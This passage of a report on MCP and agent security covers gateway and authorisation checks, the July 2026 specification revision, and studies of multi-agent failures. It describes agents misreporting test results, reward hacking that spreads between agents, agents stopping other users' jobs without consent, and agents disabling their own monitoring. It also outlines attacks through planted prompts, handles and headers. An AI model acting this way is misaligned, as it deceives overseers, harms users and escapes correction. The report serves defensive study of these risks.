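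Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a scan that listed each server's tools but never ran them, so a tool named after a dangerous command might do nothing or ask for a password when called. The company's dataset had grown to over 21,000 servers by 6 May, partly because it had started collecting only on 24 April.

Padilla's 91.8% includes any server without OAuth, even one that requires an API key (a fixed password for programs), so the share with no authentication may be lower. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 29% of servers used keys or similar tokens. Adding those to the servers with no authentication gives about 70% without OAuth, which is closer to Padilla's figure.

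Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned code rather than live servers. The scan included programs meant to run on a user's own computer, so its lower rate is weak evidence about servers already on the internet. Kraishan also checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand and found that about 29% of the exposure warnings were wrong, so the table gives two figures.

An open server isn't necessarily a serious leak. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random sample of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed over 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

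Servers also come and go quickly. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later. A security team that lists its company's servers once a quarter would miss many that appeared and vanished in between.

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning, whereas Hasan and colleagues had reported it in 5.5% of a smaller set. The scanner looked for known kinds of wording and recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the repositories, so it could have missed disguised instructions. Still, the result suggests that tool poisoning, the attack researchers discuss most, is much rarer in the registry than a missing login.

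None of these scans measured what share of agents' actions passes through a gateway. They mostly could not reach servers on laptops and inside company networks, where many of those actions happen.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement, the maintainers say the 28 July revision improves central control because gateways can now "route and authorize on headers directly".

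McLuckie (2026) makes the same case for employers in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*. Under the old version, a company had to reconstruct the context from the session to decide whether one agent could make one call for one user. It could either let each team set its own rules or build a custom proxy. With self-contained requests and a fixed format for tool schemas, a gateway can evaluate each call separately and reject malformed ones. McLuckie runs Stacklok, which sells software for this purpose, but the argument is sound, though the gateway still needs a login token to identify the caller.

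*The New MCP Specification*, by Akamai researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, warns that the revision leaves more security work to developers. Attackers can no longer steal a protocol session, but server developers have to secure what replaces it.

The replacement is a handle, a label that identifies work in progress. Suppose the company's document store lets the assistant edit a draft over several calls. Before July, the server could track the draft through the session. Now it returns a handle, perhaps "draft-17", which the model includes in its next call. If the server accepts that handle from anyone, another user's agent could guess it and read the draft. The server can prevent this by checking that the logged-in user owns the draft. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the specification contains an instruction for developers to verify such data but no standard way to do it.

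The maintainers prefer handles to hidden session data because the model can see them and pass them between tools. Kale (2026) objects in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker who can plant text in the conversation may also be able to read or replace a handle. An ownership check stops outsiders from using a stolen handle, so the title overstates the risk for a well-built server. But the check doesn't stop planted text from making the assistant use the wrong one of the user's own drafts.

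Headers can also mislead a gateway. Suppose the gateway allows calendar lookups but holds emails for approval. If a request names the calendar tool in its header and the email tool in its body, a gateway that reads only headers lets the email through. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to reject such requests, so the mismatch causes harm only if a server skips the comparison. An ordinary client copies the header from the body, so a deceived model can't produce a mismatch just by choosing a tool, but a modified client or a script the agent wrote could.

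Servers on older versions never had to make this comparison. The specification advises gateways that rely on headers to reject requests that use those versions, but a company that still depends on old servers may not want to block them. The gateway can instead read the body, which is slower but doesn't rely on the server to make the comparison. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers also forbids gateways from trusting values copied from a tool's inputs in security decisions.

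Authorisation became slightly stricter. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes six refinements, one of which ties a client's credentials to the login service that issued them. The refinements apply established practice rather than new concepts, and they help only on servers that use authorisation. Authenticating connections is still only a recommendation ("SHOULD") in the specification.

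Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that some large suppliers shipped working versions within days. Other servers will take longer. Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* warns that the 12-month notice period covers particular features, not compatibility between old and new software. A client that supports only the new version can't use a server that supports only older versions, so companies will need software that handles both, and gateways will have to apply their rules to both.

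The revision makes calls easier to check once they reach a gateway, but it does little to improve coverage because it doesn't route any more calls there.

### Who should run the check?

A host can check every tool call its own application makes, including calls to local servers. It already holds the conversation, so it can run the check without sending the user's words to another company. But an employee who uses three assistants gets three sets of rules, each chosen by a different developer, and the employer may have no record of what the assistants blocked.

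An employer can apply one set of rules to all the assistants whose traffic it controls. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Uber, which has over 60,000 agent runs a week, built a gateway and registry for its internal services. Amazon's central registry scans agent configurations before use to check whether they combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. McLuckie argues that an employer's gateway is also a good place to exchange a user's access token for a weaker one, so that the agent has less power than the user.

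This arrangement makes accountability fairly clear, since the employer sets the rules and holds the logs. The logs also create a privacy problem, because a gateway that keeps prompts and tool inputs, as MoonPay's does, can record a good deal about individual employees, but investigators need much of the same detail to reconstruct a leak. Even a full log can misidentify who acted. Kraishan estimates that about 0.5% of scanned servers pass the caller's credential to another service, which then records the action as the user's.

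A cloud provider can offer the same check to thousands of customers, including small companies with no security team. Microsoft says in the Model Context Protocol announcement that its Foundry service brings tools together at one endpoint and centralises governance, identity and monitoring. But if a provider handles messages from many companies, one faulty rule or stolen credential could affect them all. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Mittwald breach, which David describes, when one flaw in a shared MCP server exposed many customers. That server wasn't a gateway, but a gateway holding many customers' credentials would carry a similar risk.

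A registry can check a server earlier, before anyone installs it. It doesn't need to read users' messages, so it intrudes least on their privacy, but it can't monitor what the server does later. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX Security reports finding no vetting across five registries, and adds that reviewing public code wouldn't be enough because a remote server may run different code. Six listed servers used expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

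The official registry can't show whether a tool has changed, because it doesn't store tool definitions. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan found that 370 had moved to a different web host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client could distinguish them from takeovers. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep a history of tool definitions and that a change of host require new consent from the user.

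Whoever controls a check also controls who may compete. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that an open protocol can decentralise a market but may also just move the bottleneck. It recommends local processing, gateways that work with several providers, and public reports from widely used servers on how often they deny access. A provider that blocks a rival's tool for "security" would then at least leave evidence others could examine.

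### Where training reaches further

A model's training to resist planted instructions applies whichever servers the model uses, including the local and unregistered ones that a gateway misses. But it protects only that model. The office assistant's developer can't train the translation firm's agent. The large differences between models in the LivePI test also suggest that a company that switches models may lose much of the resistance it had, while a gateway's rules would stay in place.

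Training also can't protect an open server from strangers, because an ordinary program can call the server without using a model. Only the server's own access controls can block such a call.

### What a stricter standard could change

A requirement in the standard could have the most effect on default settings. Kraishan traces most of the exposure to three settings: accepting connections from any network, accepting requests from any website, and turning authentication off. Frameworks for building servers could ship with safer settings and make developers choose the risky ones explicitly. If the maintainers also required authentication instead of recommending it, a conformance test could check for it, and new servers built with the official kits would probably comply with little effort from their developers.

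The standard can also phase out a weak mechanism. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and supported dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar client register itself automatically. Every server had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had flaws involving dynamic client registration. That rate doesn't apply to all servers with OAuth, because the sample included only servers that supported the feature. The July revision deprecated the feature, but it still works for compatibility, and the flaws will remain until developers fix them or remove the feature.

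Those 119 servers also show the limits of a requirement. MCP already had detailed rules for OAuth, and the developers who adopted it still made mistakes. A new rule wouldn't get an abandoned server updated or stop a malicious one from ignoring it, and it wouldn't apply to a script that never uses MCP.

Clients could put some pressure on server developers by refusing to connect to remote servers that don't authenticate callers. The rule would need exceptions for servers that don't need authentication, such as a public weather service. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from connecting to an open server with their own software.

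## Do message checks help when the agents themselves go wrong?

An agent can do harm without anyone attacking it, because its own aims or judgement can be wrong.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix how a calendar displays dates, run ten tests and post the results to the team's project board. Nine tests pass and one fails, but the agent posts that all ten passed. It may have judged the failing test unimportant, or learned in training that finished work earns approval.

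The report is false, but the call that posts it is correct in every respect that a protocol covers. The inputs match the tool's schema, and the agent has permission to post to that board. A signature would prove only that the agent sent these words. Faramesh would probably permit the action, and a data-flow system would find no untrusted source behind it.

A check could still catch this falsehood, because the true result also passed through the message layer when the test program replied. A monitor with a record of the session, such as one of Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel Agents, could compare the agent's post with that reply. A more dependable fix is to have the test program post its own results and make the board reject test results from anyone else, so that the agent can't post a false result, whatever its reasons.

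### Harms that a limit on actions contains

Limits like these work against harms that someone can describe in advance, such as spending above a cap, deleting a database or emailing a file outside the company. They work equally well whether the agent is deceived, mistaken or dishonest, as long as it has no other way to take the same action.

Message checks don't contain harm that an agent does within its permissions, such as emailing invented figures to Dana. They also do little about omissions, because if an agent never runs the tests, there is no message to block.

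A limit can also move the failure elsewhere. If the board accepts only the test program's results, the agent can write code that passes the test without fixing the dates, and the program will accurately report a pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

### Rejected cheats still spread

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking passes between agents in 17 preregistered experiments. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

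The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. They could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This required only the tools they had for honest work, so a list of permitted tools would not have stopped them.

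Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

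Of the agents that read a record of the system accepting a cheat, 94% went on to cheat too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) cheated. A more accurate reviewer could hardly have helped, since this one caught almost every cheat. Many reviewers are much less accurate. In TeamBench, a set of tests for teams of agents, AI verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader.

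One of Vaid's explanations is that other agents can still learn a method from a rejected cheat. The cheating code had passed, while every correct solution had failed. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but the experiments didn't test this.

Warnings helped if they came early. When the record had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 18 of 84 after an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in chat. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

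Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat later. Among agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

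Most of these agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Some evidence comes from other settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents that spread a cheat through a shared library, which automatically stored every accepted proof. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that bad behaviour also seems to have spread among agents in a real incident. The foundation cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear, because the agents that found the others' messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

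### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can also produce a harmful result without any agent breaking a rule. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to look for the cause and try to fix it.

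In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible with the data they had. The researchers compared how this conflict was handled by a single agent and by a team of eight coders and a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts. In a second task, the agents had to build a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation.

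In the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built programs with a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of programs built by a single agent. In the news task, the same model had the smallest gap, three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with all five models combined.

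| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote and gave to every coder. Each helped in some cases, but only the two together helped fairly reliably. Group chat improved the average result in the sepsis task because it helped Mythos Preview by 54 points, but Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with it. Having agents review each other's work also did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

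The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility. According to an AI annotator that read the transcripts, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this analysis doesn't establish cause.

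The sepsis score also rewards caution, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case. Teams with both a lead and a document may therefore have outscored single agents because they were more cautious, rather than because they had better judgement. The researchers used Anthropic's constitution to score ten consulting tasks for ethics, and having both a lead and a document worked best for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

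### Agents that serve different users

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a limited resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table shows results for teams whose agents could communicate.

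| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without a displaced patient losing theirs. In the fourth setting, which covers group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

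Some agents helped their own users at others' expense. In the computing-budget tests, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The agents did this through valid calls to an MCP tool. A rule that only a job's owner may stop it would prevent such calls regardless of motive. The rule might also reduce the group's total output, because runs with this interference usually scored higher.

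More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other but still had shared patient notes did better than agents that could message each other, 81.0% to 69.5%.

In group orders, the agent that checked out had almost always been sent the relevant request, but had it in context only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers therefore added a guard to the MCP server that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. They reran the failed cases and counted how often the team now honoured the request:

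| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain rerun | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Checkout blocked until messages are read | 73.1% | 62.3% |

This is good evidence that a check on the message path can help when there is no attacker. The guard only requires one step to come before another, regardless of message content, so it addresses an omission that a content filter would miss.

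Other failures needed different fixes. Giving the team a lead made no difference at checkout but improved the results for the computing budget at every team size. In the clinic, three extra instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both better than the coordinator's results.

### What correcting messages can and can't change

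The best evidence for correcting messages comes from *From Spark to Fire* (2026), in which Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted one false claim in a team's conversation and measured whether it reached the final result. Their software intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims, checks the doubtful ones and removes those it rejects before other agents read them. Depending on the setting, it kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting processed about 4.5 times as much text per successful run as self-review did.

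Detecting the false claim barely helped unless the software could also remove it. In a separate test of the software's parts, 3.1% of runs stayed free of the claim when the software could detect it but not block or withdraw it, compared with 2.2% with no defence. A comparison system that checked and removed whole messages kept the claim out of 79% of runs, but only 11% ended with a usable, uncontaminated result.

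None of these studies tested a protocol standard, so their implications for MCP or A2A are inferred. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a gateway that finds a cheat should withhold it from other agents rather than forward it with a warning label. This might reduce the spread Vaid observed, although a false claim is easier to check against a reference than code that passes its tests.

Even perfect removal wouldn't have prevented the cheating in Vaid's first round, because the record was empty. A shared rule about what the system would accept triggered the cheating, and the remedy was to change that rule. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance.

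Changing agents' roles is a different kind of fix from filtering their messages. In the sepsis task, deleting a bad message would not have made any agent test the complete program. One agent had to have that job and the authority to repair other agents' work. A protocol could carry a safety document to every agent, and a gateway could allow only the lead to release the program, but neither would ensure that the lead did the job well.

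A standard could probably support these arrangements by recording who is responsible for a task, which steps must come first and whether someone has withdrawn an approval. But the right arrangement depends on the work, as the mixed results for lead agents show, so it would be hard to write a single one into a protocol for everybody.

### When training has failed

Outside checks matter most when training has failed, because developers can't rely on the agent's own judgement to keep it from misbehaving. Developers may also not know that training has failed. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, so testing them individually would have made them look much safer than they were in a team.

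OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It credits the limited, monitored release with making the problems visible, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

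Message checks have to be beyond the agent's control. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The check also has to act in time. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* that an action may be complete before its monitoring raises a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. It therefore recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions.

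The main objection is that outside checks can't give an agent good aims. They block some actions, but the agent still chooses among the rest with the same judgement that failed. An agent that prioritizes a passing grade over working code will still do so after a gateway blocks one cheat, and may look for another that the rules allow.

Training can sometimes produce behaviour that message checks can't, such as reporting a faulty test. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, giving the developer the information needed to fix it. A filter that blocked the cheat would have left the faulty test in place unless someone investigated the blocked attempt.

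But that result covers one model on one kind of task. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, using a different setup, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
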